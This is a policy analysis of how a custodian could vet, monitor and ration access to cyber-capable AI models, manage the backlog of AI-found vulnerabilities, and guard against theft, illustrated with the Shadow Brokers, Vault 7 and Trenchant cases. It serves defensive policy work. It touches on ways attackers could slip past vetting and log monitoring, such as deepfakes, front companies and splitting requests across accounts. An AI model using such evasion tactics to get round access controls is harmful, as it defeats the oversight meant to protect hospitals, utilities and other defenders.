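The custodian first establishes the applicant's identity. A firm applying for access supplies its registration number, and its director shows a passport and takes a live selfie. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Stolen documents or a convincing deepfake might still get past these checks. A foreign intelligence service could also register a real company and wait until it looked established. Among honest applicants, the checks are hardest on those in countries with poor registries and on researchers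 who publish under a pseudonym because they fear lawsuits or their own government.

The firm then has to prove it has authority to test the system. The hospital can sign a letter listing the network addresses and dates of the test, and the custodian can phone the hospital on a number it looked up itself. Technical proof is harder to forge. Anthropic asks applicants who use a cloud provider to run a command showing that they administer the account. This doesn't prove they have the hospital's permission, since an attacker who had taken over its account could run the same command. Getting this authority confirmed can also be tedious, because suppliers may run parts of the hospital's network and each may have to agree. This check does little for open-source code, which anyone may download and study.

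Stating a purpose is the easiest step to fake. The firm might write that it wants to find out whether an outsider can read patient records through the appointment system. The custodian can't verify this in advance, but it can later compare the statement with what the firm did. Developers are also trying to make models better at judging intent. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports that OpenAI trained its newest security model to be more cautious in judging intent, but such a model has little evidence of intent besides what the user gives it. Requiring a detailed purpose also burdens researchers who are exploring and don't yet know what they will find.

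Next, the custodian matches the permissions to the task. The firm is attacking the appointment system, so it doesn't need help writing exploits for heart monitors. Applicants have a reason to exaggerate their needs, so the custodian can ask what they tried with fewer permissions. If the permissions are too narrow, a tester who finds a way into a second system has to stop and apply again. Anthropic reduces the delay by granting any lower tier an applicant qualifies for while it reviews the rest of the request. Even approved users may get refusals, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting a lot of them.

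The custodian logs the firm's use while it works. Login times and the number of requests can reveal a stolen account without anyone reading the requests themselves. But the custodian needs their contents to notice that the firm is attacking the wrong hospital, and those may include patient data and details of the hospital's weaknesses. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep such records in cloud storage they control. That would protect secrets, but the custodian would need to be sure the customer couldn't alter the records. An attacker might also split a break-in into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts.

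Somebody then has to review the logs. Software can flag requests that don't fit the stated purpose or target, and a person can check those and a random sample of the rest. A false alarm could halt the hospital's test overnight, so a reviewer should be on duty whenever the software can block users.

Finally, the custodian renews or revokes the approval. Under the framework, access could last only until a particular task is done, which would suit the hospital test. A permanent security team would need access for longer, perhaps a year. At renewal, the custodian can check whether the firm has changed owners or its testers have left. Anthropic lets customers in its upper two tiers add only people from the team named in the application, which makes it harder for a firm to win approval by naming experts and then give the accounts to other people.

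### How many impostors get in

To use invented numbers, suppose 200,000 people and organisations apply, and 0.5% of them are malicious. The custodian catches 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones.

| | Applicants | Admitted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Honest | 199,000 | 189,050 | 9,950 |
| Total | 200,000 | 189,100 | 10,900 |

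About one admitted user in 3,800 is malicious. But 91% of refused applicants are honest, so a refusal is poor evidence of bad intent. If companies shared a blacklist of everyone they had refused, they would mostly be passing on the names of honest people.

The custodian could use stricter checks. Suppose they catch 99% of malicious applicants but also reject 15% of honest ones. The number of impostors admitted would fall from 50 to 10, while the number of honest applicants rejected would rise from 9,950 to 29,850. The custodian would reject about 500 more honest applicants for each additional impostor it kept out. The remaining impostors are also likely to be the most dangerous, because careless criminals fail the checks more often than patient, well-funded spies do.

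Limiting what each user can reach may be a better way to reduce harm. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that each of the 50 impostors could attack 1,000 organisations before anyone noticed, or 50,000 in total. If the custodian confined each user to 20 approved targets, the total would fall to 1,000, without refusing any honest applicants. To get the same reduction from vetting alone, the custodian would have to catch 99.9% of malicious applicants.

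This calculation is too optimistic for software that many organisations share. Someone entitled to test one FreeBSD server can learn how to break into other servers with the same flaw. The custodian therefore also has to limit what leaves its systems. For example, a repair service keeps the exploit and returns only a patch.

Anthropic estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of users, so 200,000 applicants is near the low end. With 500,000 applicants and the original error rates, the custodian would admit 125 impostors and refuse 24,875 honest applicants. Staffing would also be a problem. If each application took two hours, 200,000 of them would occupy 250 reviewers for a year, assuming each worked 1,600 hours, and many users would then be due for renewal.

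A custodian could reduce its work by approving service providers instead of every defender. If each provider looked after 100 clients, 2,000 approvals could cover 200,000 organisations. But a malicious provider could harm 100 clients that trusted it, so providers would need closer vetting than ordinary users. Anthropic's rules for such services help somewhat, since clients never prompt the model and receive only finished work that the provider's staff have reviewed.

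### Who goes first

Even if all its users were safe, a custodian would probably run short of reviewers and computing power. It could ration access by public importance, ability to pay or place in a queue.

Any gatekeeper with too few places has to choose an order, although OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios. It would be better to rank applicants by how much safer the public would become if they got in next than by their public importance. Importance seems the fairest basis, but the framework's measures of it, which include an organisation's number of users, its market share and how many others rely on it, favour companies like Microsoft, which can afford to protect themselves and have strong commercial reasons to do so. Ranking by added safety might put a small company that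 maintains software for 300 rural clinics ahead of a famous hospital. Unfortunately, added safety is hard to measure, and most applicants will claim to be essential.

Charging full price for access would cover the custodian's costs and discourage pointless scans. But it would also let a bank outbid a water utility, even though a contaminated water supply can do more harm than a bank's lost profits. A queue is easy to explain and leaves little room for bribery, but it favours organisations that heard about the scheme early and had their paperwork ready.

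A mixture of rules would avoid the worst results. The custodian could publish a few classes of importance, review applicants within each class in the order they apply, and charge according to what each can afford. Out of every 1,000 reviews, it might keep 100 for emergencies, 600 for the most important class and 300 for everyone else. The exact split matters less than reserving some reviews for the less important classes, because otherwise a small applicant might never get one.

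### Poor utilities, maintainers and independent researchers

Access to a model doesn't solve a poor utility's most basic problems. The framework examines five cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure, and attackers exploited no major software vulnerability in three of them. At Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company attacked in 2021, a remote login lacked multi-factor authentication, the extra check that stops someone from getting in with only a stolen password. A model might have detected this, but someone would still have had to add the check.

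Anthropic's lowest tier requires multi-factor authentication, so a utility with this weakness could be refused the tool that might find it. Dropping the requirement would be unwise, because a thief could then use the utility's account to attack others. It would be better for a vetted provider's staff to run the model and help with the repairs. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* describes an open letter that OpenAI published on 27 August with the backing of Anthropic, Microsoft and many security companies. The letter calls for hospitals, water utilities and local governments to get this kind of hands-on support, along with capable AI and authorised testing. Some signatories sell these services and would profit, but the need is still real.

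OpenAI followed with a programme for utilities with few resources. It will let them review old code, confirm vulnerabilities and test patches, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026), which notes that more services and training won't solve all of infrastructure's decades-old problems. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI helps defenders when trusted access comes with quick prioritisation and effective repair. It asks Congress to fund work by local utilities, small businesses and open-source projects. Without such funding, a custodian would mostly serve organisations that could pay for repairs themselves.

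Open-source maintainers have an advantage as applicants because their work is public. A custodian could ask a maintainer to post a short code in the project's official repository, at no cost to either side. This would show that the applicant controls the project, but not that they are honest. In 2024, an attacker put a backdoor, or hidden means of access, into XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, after contributing to it for more than two years and becoming a maintainer. A repair service would be safer for maintainers too, especially if a second maintainer or an outside expert approved each patch.

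Independent researchers are harder to vet because there are so many of them. HackerOne, which connects researchers with organisations that pay for reports of flaws, has over a million registered users, although most are probably inactive or hobbyists. The framework estimates that there are perhaps tens of thousands of skilled people, and predicts that independent researchers will be among the first to lose access if a model's capability jumps. Anthropic and OpenAI already restrict individuals to the lowest tiers of their programmes. A custodian could offer them a supervised online laboratory that keeps the model, the target and any exploit inside. When vetting them, the custodian could accept a record of responsibly reported flaws as evidence, and let a university vouch for newcomers without one. Sponsors can abuse that power, so a university's support should never be the only way to gain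 access.

### Appeals

In the invented example, 9,950 of the 10,900 refused applicants are honest and have good reason to appeal. Suppose all 10,900 appeal, and a second reviewer is as accurate as the first but makes mistakes independently. The second reviewer would admit about 9,450 more honest applicants and about 48 more malicious ones, nearly doubling the number of malicious applicants admitted. That increase may be too risky for unrestricted exploit development, but it is easier to accept for a service that returns patches. The custodian could therefore be more generous with appeals in its lower tiers and ask for new evidence in the higher ones.

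Allowing repeated applications makes it more likely that an impostor will get in. An impostor with a 5% chance of passing each independent review has about a 40% chance of getting in within ten attempts. With Anthropic's seven-day wait between applications, ten attempts would take little more than two months. But reviews needn't be independent, since a reviewer who can see the earlier applications may notice that a person's employer or purpose has changed since the last refusal.

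An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision and who must answer by a deadline. The applicant needs at least a general reason, such as "we could not confirm that you own this software". If the full reason would help impostors or expose an intelligence source, an independent reviewer could see it in confidence. A user who loses access partway through a task needs more protection than a new applicant. Unless the custodian suspects an attack, it could keep defensive functions on during the appeal, so that an error in an identity check doesn't stop a hospital halfway through a repair.

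### Emergency access

CERT-In, India's national cyber incident response agency, advises organisations to fix or contain known flaws in internet-facing and critical systems within 12 hours where feasible, according to Singh in *Knowledge Nugget*. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for its lowest access tier within two days, which is four times as long. A custodian should therefore approve hospitals, utilities and the firms that respond to break-ins before they need help.

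Some victims of cyberattacks will still call without prior approval. A duty officer could phone back on the organisation's public number and grant 72 hours of access to analyse logs and malicious software from the caller's own systems. This access would not include help with exploits, and a reviewer would check the work afterwards.

Criminals often create urgency to make people skip checks. An attacker might pose as the victim's head of security during a break-in he had started himself. The narrow permissions would keep him from getting an exploit, but he could still learn which traces of the break-in the defenders had found. If the break-in had disabled the hospital's phones, the duty officer would need another contact, such as the national cyber agency.

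### Foreign governments

Singh reports that CERT-In has gained access to Mythos Preview and is running small, controlled experiments. Earlier reports named other Indian participants, including the National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre. That centre is part of India's technical intelligence agency, so it raises the same worry as the NSA. In June, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU agency ENISA had also received access.

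Giving ENISA or NATO access could extend it to many countries. ENISA works with 27 member states and NATO has 32, several of which have hacking units. A custodian could approve a named team for particular systems and require the team to get permission again before passing an exploit to a member government. The team could still share patches with everyone.

Proof of authority is also weak evidence of safe use when a government applies. Suppose CERT-In asks to test a controller used in Indian power stations, and Pakistan uses the same controller. CERT-In may lawfully own its copy and have good reason to protect it, but India could also use the results to attack Pakistan's grid. Refusing the request would leave both countries exposed. The custodian could instead test the controller itself and report any flaws to the manufacturer, which could fix them for both countries.

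Governments will sometimes disagree about who should get access. For American models, the US government has the final say in practice, because it can order the developer to cut off foreign users, as it did in June. An international custodian could give every member a veto, but rivals would block access for each other's defenders. It could decide by majority vote instead, but a vote wouldn't bind the US government.

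A more workable rule would admit foreign defensive agencies that met published criteria unless the custodian's host government objected in writing before a deadline. The objection would have to name the permissions it covered and would expire unless renewed. The custodian could publish the number of objections and keep sending fixes to the makers of affected software. The US government could still refuse access, but it would have to do so openly. Other countries might want a model from a second country, or an open model they could run themselves, in case they were refused access. Singh notes that India has limited ability to build advanced models, so for now its choice is mostly between foreign suppliers.

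## What happens to the vulnerabilities found

A custodian would soon have a long list of unfixed flaws that a thief could use without the model, even if it admitted only honest users and nobody stole the model itself. On 22 May 2026, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software that it had not yet reported to the maintainers. By 2 November, according to Anthropic (2026), it had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities and knew of patches for only 629.

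Keeping a flaw secret gives limited protection, because someone else may find it. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of exploits and estimated that outsiders discover 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated a rate of 15% to 20%. Both estimates predate models that can search thousands of programs. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, has since seen several researchers report the same AI-discovered flaw.

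So far, the flaws that AI finds don't seem to have caused unusual harm. VulnCheck found that attackers were no more likely to exploit them than other flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, according to CyberScoop. But those flaws had been disclosed, so defenders could read about them. A leaked list of undisclosed flaws would tell attackers about flaws that most defenders had never heard of.

### From detection to publication

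Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker about a flaw privately and publishes the details after a fix is released or a deadline passes. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that could forge certificates, the files that let a device recognise a genuine website. A criminal could have used it to make a copy of a bank's site look real. The flaw now has a patch, but similar flaws can wait a long time at several stages of this process.

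The model first produces distinct crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has checked, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) calls candidates. One of Anthropic's outside security firms, or occasionally Anthropic itself, then reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report. This review is the first long delay. On 8 October Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000.

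Skipping the check would only move the work to somebody else. The security company JFrog examined 55 entries in the public CVE catalogue that came from a single source and found that AI had invented 54 of them. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the invented entries still reached the US government's official database.

Next, the finder tells the software's maintainers privately. Maintainers used to complain mainly about worthless reports, but Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Infosecurity Magazine that since the spring they have also been getting too many good ones. Some have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Even important projects may have few people to handle the reports. The PHP Foundation, which supports a programming language behind about 70% of the web, has two full-time employees and 13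 contractors, according to UA.News' *Palo Alto Networks reports tenfold rise in incidents*.

Anthropic said in May that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw that Mythos Preview finds. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported. The average probably reflects the easier fixes, since a flaw that takes six months to patch could not yet have counted towards it.

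Then people have to install the patch. With a library like wolfSSL, each device maker first has to build the new version into its own product and issue an update. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take* (2026) reports that 45% of IT service providers in an ENISA survey took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Attackers don't need that long. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that in June Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, at about $2,000 each.

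Anthropic's policy is to publish the details of a vulnerability 90 days after reporting it, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. Suppose it reports a flaw on day 0 and the maintainers release a patch on day 14. Anthropic publishes the details on about day 59, but a provider that takes more than three months to install the patch won't have it in place until after day 104. Its customers are exposed for at least 45 days after publication, and for at least 90 days after the patch came out and anyone could start working out the flaw from it.

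The starting point of the 90 days also matters. Anthropic describes the industry's convention as counting from discovery, but Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, counts from its report to the maker. If the count starts at discovery, a slow reviewer can use up most of the maintainers' time. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported that ten undisclosed flaws had already passed the 90 days and 168 more soon would. Counting from the report is fairer to maintainers, but the finder then needs a separate deadline for reporting, or it could withhold a flaw indefinitely without breaking any rule.

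### Glasswing's results

Glasswing's first weeks turned up more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Anthropic did not say in May how many of these its roughly 50 partners had checked or patched, because it thought details could endanger users. It did say that Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity.

Anthropic published a fuller count for its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects:

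| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | – |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | – |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | – | – |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

Of the 1,752 candidates that people checked, 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved their high or critical rating. The model therefore overrated nearly a third of the real flaws, so maintainers shouldn't use its ratings alone to decide what to fix first. Its ratings were more accurate in the April sample, in which experts agreed exactly with 89% of them.

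Anthropic had sent 1,129 findings without this check directly to maintainers who asked for them, and Mythos Preview rated 175 of these high or critical. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records that 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE entry or a GitHub security advisory, the public notices that tell users to update.

Organisations repair their own code much faster because they don't have to find a volunteer, explain the problem and wait for a reply. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. This speed helps a custodian whose clients send in their own software, but not one that scans other people's.

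By November, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck was calling the results "underwhelming". Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives his count from Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of the 7,349 entries, 1,654 were duplicates and Anthropic had withdrawn 419, leaving 5,276. Of these, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 had reached maintainers but had no recorded fix, and Anthropic had yet to report 193. Garrity divided the 217 fixes by all 37,966 findings to get a repair rate of about half a percent.

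That comparison is too harsh, because most of the 37,966 are unchecked candidates. Garrity also concluded that patching had stalled, because the ledger had added only 15 fixes since September. But the number of patched flaws on Anthropic's separate dashboard rose from 421 to 629 over roughly the same period. The ledger may be out of date. That would make it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's claims, but it wouldn't show that maintainers had stopped fixing flaws. According to the dashboard, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% in May to 12% in November, which is still low.

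Anthropic responded to the backlog with OSS Scanner, a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort through the results themselves. By October, Anthropic had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He analysed 34 and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but minor. Curl is unusually well tested, so false alarms may be more common there than elsewhere. Still, Anthropic's claimed accuracy of 94.2% applies to findings that its outside reviewers have assessed, and a maintainer who takes the raw output can expect much lower accuracy.

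The European evidence is more favourable. OpenAI says the ENISA and CERT-EU review covered 27 software projects and used several companies' models, including its own, and that maintainers confirmed 95% of the 88 issues they assessed. ENISA had separately used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, and all four now have fixes. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's routers. Researchers directed the work and tested each finding on real equipment. CERT Polska then confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed.

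Offering a fix along with the report seems to help. By August, the security firm Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs across 70 open-source codebases. Maintainers had accepted fixes for 466, or 23%, and were considering another 213. The codebases belonged to a joint initiative, so their maintainers may have been more willing than most to accept fixes. It may still be worth a custodian's time to prepare a patch, even when the maintainers will want to change it.

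### Gold Eagle

The US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate work on AI-discovered flaws, on 14 July 2026. Its legal basis is section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, which required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with volunteer companies. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the Department of Homeland Security through CISA, and the Defense Department through the director of the NSA. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the Treasury houses Gold Eagle, with support from the other departments.

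Suppose two companies' models find the same flaw in a payroll program and both companies report it. Gold Eagle is meant to confirm the flaw, merge the reports and rank it by urgency. It then passes selected reports to VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center platform that Akrites is also building on. The finders, the payroll company and the coordinators can discuss the flaw privately there and agree when to publish. Engineers from government and industry are supposed to help with the most urgent fixes. People who find flaws in the ordinary way should keep using VINCE directly, according to CISA guidance quoted in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

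The service could spare maintainers from reading duplicate reports of the same flaw. It could also warn small utilities that have nobody to look for flaws. Bob Costello, a former CISA official, considers this especially valuable (in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*). But the government began collecting flaws before it had finished a system for sharing them without leaks. Two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) noted that there was still no guidance on confidentiality or on how officials would set priorities.

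At the launch, the White House said that Gold Eagle had "begun to intake and prioritize" flaws. As of December, there appears to be no public count of the reports it has received or the fixes it has produced, so outsiders cannot tell whether it improves on VINCE alone.

### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

When American agencies learn of a flaw that isn't publicly known, they use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for spying, law enforcement or military use. "Equities" are the interests each agency has in the decision. The government published the current charter in November 2017.

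The review board has ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the Departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department and also runs the secretariat.

An agency that finds a qualifying flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to respond. If they disagree, their experts try to settle the matter before it goes to the board. The board votes if it can't reach a consensus, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. After a decision to disclose, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven business days. The board reconsiders each flaw it has kept secret at least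 once a year.

Under the charter, the government should disclose a flaw unless it has "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it. Agencies have to consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, whether others are likely to find the flaw and whether users would install a patch. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is for intelligence or police work, and whether another method would do. They also consider how American companies and foreign relations would be affected if people found out that the government had known about the flaw.

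The exceptions could be large. An agency doesn't have to put a flaw through the normal review if an agreement with a partner or a sensitive operation restricts its disclosure. The partner could be an allied spy agency or a company that sells exploits on condition of secrecy. The agency reports these flaws directly to the board's chair, and the rules for them are in a classified annex. The process also doesn't cover badly configured systems or products built without security features.

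The government has published few numbers. In 2015 the NSA said it had historically disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. The intelligence director's office later reported that agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which they had submitted in earlier years. The office didn't publish the number they kept, so nobody can calculate a disclosure rate for that year.

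Those 39 disclosures in a year are few compared with the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by November. The Pentagon uses Mythos to find and patch flaws in government systems, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*. If such work turned up thousands of new flaws in commercial software, ten agencies could not discuss each one and would need a quick rule for most of them. Disclosure would be the sensible default because rival models make it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw.

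### Could the government attack with a reported flaw?

A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle will probably worry that the NSA might use it. The NSA's director had a formal role in setting up the clearinghouse. The Defense Department sponsors the Carnegie Mellon institute that built the intake platform, and the institute must fully disclose its affairs to the department. K&L Gates thinks this duty may conflict with the confidentiality companies expect when they submit information.

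Hiding a submitted flaw for long would be difficult, because the company already knows about it and can tell the maker directly. Once a flaw reaches VINCE, the CERT Coordination Center also usually publishes it 45 days after the first report, even without a patch, unless there is a good reason to change the date. But Gold Eagle passes on only selected reports, so a flaw could be held up before it reaches VINCE, and outsiders would not know whether an official had blocked it or merely ranked it low.

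An agency could also exploit a flaw while others were trying to fix it. It might read a report the day it arrived and use the flaw against foreign networks until their owners installed the patch, which could take months. Agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw, but it doesn't require them to stop using the flaw in the meantime.

The strongest legal barrier is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It lets agencies use information received under it only for listed purposes, mainly protecting systems from cyber threats and investigating certain crimes. Foreign espionage is not on the list, although an agency might argue that spying on a foreign hacking group protects American systems. The law also requires Homeland Security's sharing system to pass reports to other departments, including Defense, so the NSA, which is part of Defense,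 can still receive them.

This protection may not cover every submission. K&L Gates warns companies not to assume that the law covers reports sent through a university-run platform. The law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. If it expired, the limits would still apply to information that companies had already shared, but not to new reports. At the launch, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal.

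CISA made a clearer promise in a 2020 directive on security flaws in federal agencies' internet-facing systems, when it committed not to submit the vulnerabilities it received to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Officials could extend that promise to Gold Eagle and forbid the intelligence agencies from using its reports for attacks. Until they do, foreign software companies have little reason to trust Gold Eagle with unfixed flaws, and American companies have reason to hesitate too.

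### Disclosure rules for a custodian

Reporting a flaw only to the product's maker limits how many people know about it, but relies on the maker to fix it. If a maker of valve controllers refused to pay for a patch, water utilities would go on using them without knowing that an attacker could open the valves.

Reporting a flaw to a product's maker can also disclose it to a government. Since September 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to its industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers at the Atlantic Council found in 2023 that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies connected to Chinese intelligence. A custodian that reports a flaw to a Chinese manufacturer should therefore expect Chinese officials to learn about it before most users have a patch.

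Since 11 September 2026, a narrower EU rule has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. This leaves out most of what a custodian would find. Even so, AI may uncover flaws faster than companies can check and report them under the existing deadlines, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges*.

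Sharing every flaw with all governments would treat them equally, but it would also give each one working attacks against the others, and every additional recipient could leak them. Microsoft shares details of flaws with selected security companies shortly before it releases patches. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese firm, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking the confidentiality agreement. A custodian that shared flaws with the spy agencies of 190 countries would have much less control over them than Microsoft has over those companies. It could instead warn national defensive agencies when an attack had begun or when operators needed to protect themselves before a patch was ready.

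A fixed publication deadline puts pressure on the software's maker to fix a flaw and stops a custodian from quietly accumulating flaws. Google reported in 2019 that makers had met Project Zero's deadline for over 95% of the flaws it sent them, but many of those makers were large companies. A volunteer who receives 40 reports can't fix them all in time, even under public pressure.

A custodian should probably report a flaw to the maker first, with a deadline that only a written decision can extend. It could take up to 14 days to report a confirmed flaw, then give the maker 90 days to fix it. If the valve company still refused, the custodian would publicly warn utilities to disconnect the controllers from the internet, without explaining the flaw. Attackers would then know roughly where to look and might find the rest with a good model, but the utilities could protect themselves. If a maker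 neglects a flaw that operators cannot work around, the custodian might do better to pay someone to write the patch.

Outsiders need a way to check that the custodian obeys these deadlines. When the custodian confirms a flaw, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the report. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone who later sees the report can use it to check that the report existed on that date. Carlini and colleagues did this for some of Mythos Preview's findings in April. A custodian could still hide a flaw by not publishing a fingerprint, so an auditor would also have to compare the published fingerprints with the model's logs.

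The custodian could also keep the list short by scanning only as much software as its staff can check and maintainers can repair. A maintainer with time for five reports a month would get five, and the custodian would wait before scanning the project again. The objection is that attackers with a similar model won't wait to look for the same flaws. That is a good reason to scan the most widely used software early and pay for extra help with repairs, but a weaker reason to collect thousands of findings about smaller projects when nobody has time to read them.

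## How exclusive control is lost: theft, insiders and rival models

Restricting a cyber-capable model holds attackers back only until they get access to that model or an equivalent one. They can steal the weights, bribe someone who handles them, use a legitimate customer's login, or wait for another developer to release an equally capable model. There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading cyber-capable model. But thieves have taken hacking tools from two American intelligence agencies and a contractor, all of which had strong reasons to guard them.

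### The Shadow Brokers and WannaCry

The National Security Agency used an exploit called EternalBlue for more than five years. It relied on two flaws in how older versions of Windows share files over a network. According to SC Magazine, some agency staff thought the exploit was so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaws. The agency told Microsoft only in early 2017, after a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had stolen the exploit (The Next Web's *NSA knew about the vulnerability exploited by NotPetya for over 5 years* (2017)).

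In March, Microsoft patched the flaw exploited by EternalBlue, an NSA hacking tool. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools in April. Fortune (2017) describes the group as widely believed to be a front for the Russian government. In May, attackers built a modified version of EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that spread from computer to computer, encrypted files and demanded payment. It infected more than 300,000 machines. NotPetya, another destructive program, used the same exploit in June. CyberScoop's *The leaked NSA hacking tool that will wreak havoc* reported that experts expected hackers to keep reusing the exploit for years.

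The NSA has not said publicly when it lost the files, so outsiders can't tell how long the theft went unnoticed. No court appears to have convicted anyone of being behind the Shadow Brokers.

Security experts told Fortune that the NSA had disclosed the flaw responsibly, and that the Shadow Brokers and users who hadn't installed the patch were more directly to blame for WannaCry. That is fair for the two months before the attack, when a patch was available, but less convincing for the previous five years, when the agency used the flaw instead of having it fixed. Even when the NSA finally disclosed the flaw, officials did not tell the public how serious it was, according to Goodin, in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, so companies had less reason to install the patch quickly.

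### Vault 7

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence and for a time helped administer one of its servers. In April 2016 he restored his own control of a project after managers had removed him from it. They noticed, warned him and ordered developers' administrator rights moved to another division. But an administrator session he had secretly opened earlier still worked after the transfer.

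On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, Schulte used that session to restore his rights and copy the centre's entire development archives from the backups. He then returned the network to its earlier state and deleted hundreds of log files, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison*. The CIA found out 321 days later, on 7 March 2017, when WikiLeaks began publishing the material as "Vault 7".

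The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimates that between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data were stolen. The range is so wide because the agency had not monitored what users did on the network that held the files. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the files and not published them, the CIA might still not have known about the theft.

Staff shared administrator passwords, and nothing effective stopped them from using removable drives. The centre had not separated most of its sensitive tools from one another, and users could reach old data indefinitely. Yet the network met every CIA requirement at the time, so it would have passed a compliance audit. The task force thought WikiLeaks probably did not have the "Gold" folder of finished tools, which was better protected and, at several terabytes, harder to export.

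Prosecutors said the leak cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars and harmed its ability to collect intelligence, but Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) calls the leaks "largely inconsequential" because most were instruction manuals for old tools. Both could be right if the CIA had to replace tools that outsiders could do little with. Schulte's 40-year sentence also covers child sexual abuse material and lying to the FBI, so it is a poor measure of how courts punish the theft of hacking tools alone.

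The centre also built its tools without planning how to limit the harm if they leaked. A custodian could avoid that mistake by keeping a report ready for the maker of every product with an unfixed flaw on its list, and sending all the reports the day it suspected a theft.

### The Trenchant sales

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence company L3Harris, sells exploits to the US government and its close allies. In April 2022 one of its employees, Peter Williams, wrote under a false name to Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys and resells exploits. Over the next three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero for cryptocurrency. His contracts promised him up to $4 million, and he collected about $1.3 million.

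Trenchant kept its tools on a network with no internet connection, but Williams could see everything on it and carried the code out on a portable device. In October 2024, two and a half years after his first message, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its products. The company had recently made Williams its general manager, and it put him in charge of the internal investigation.

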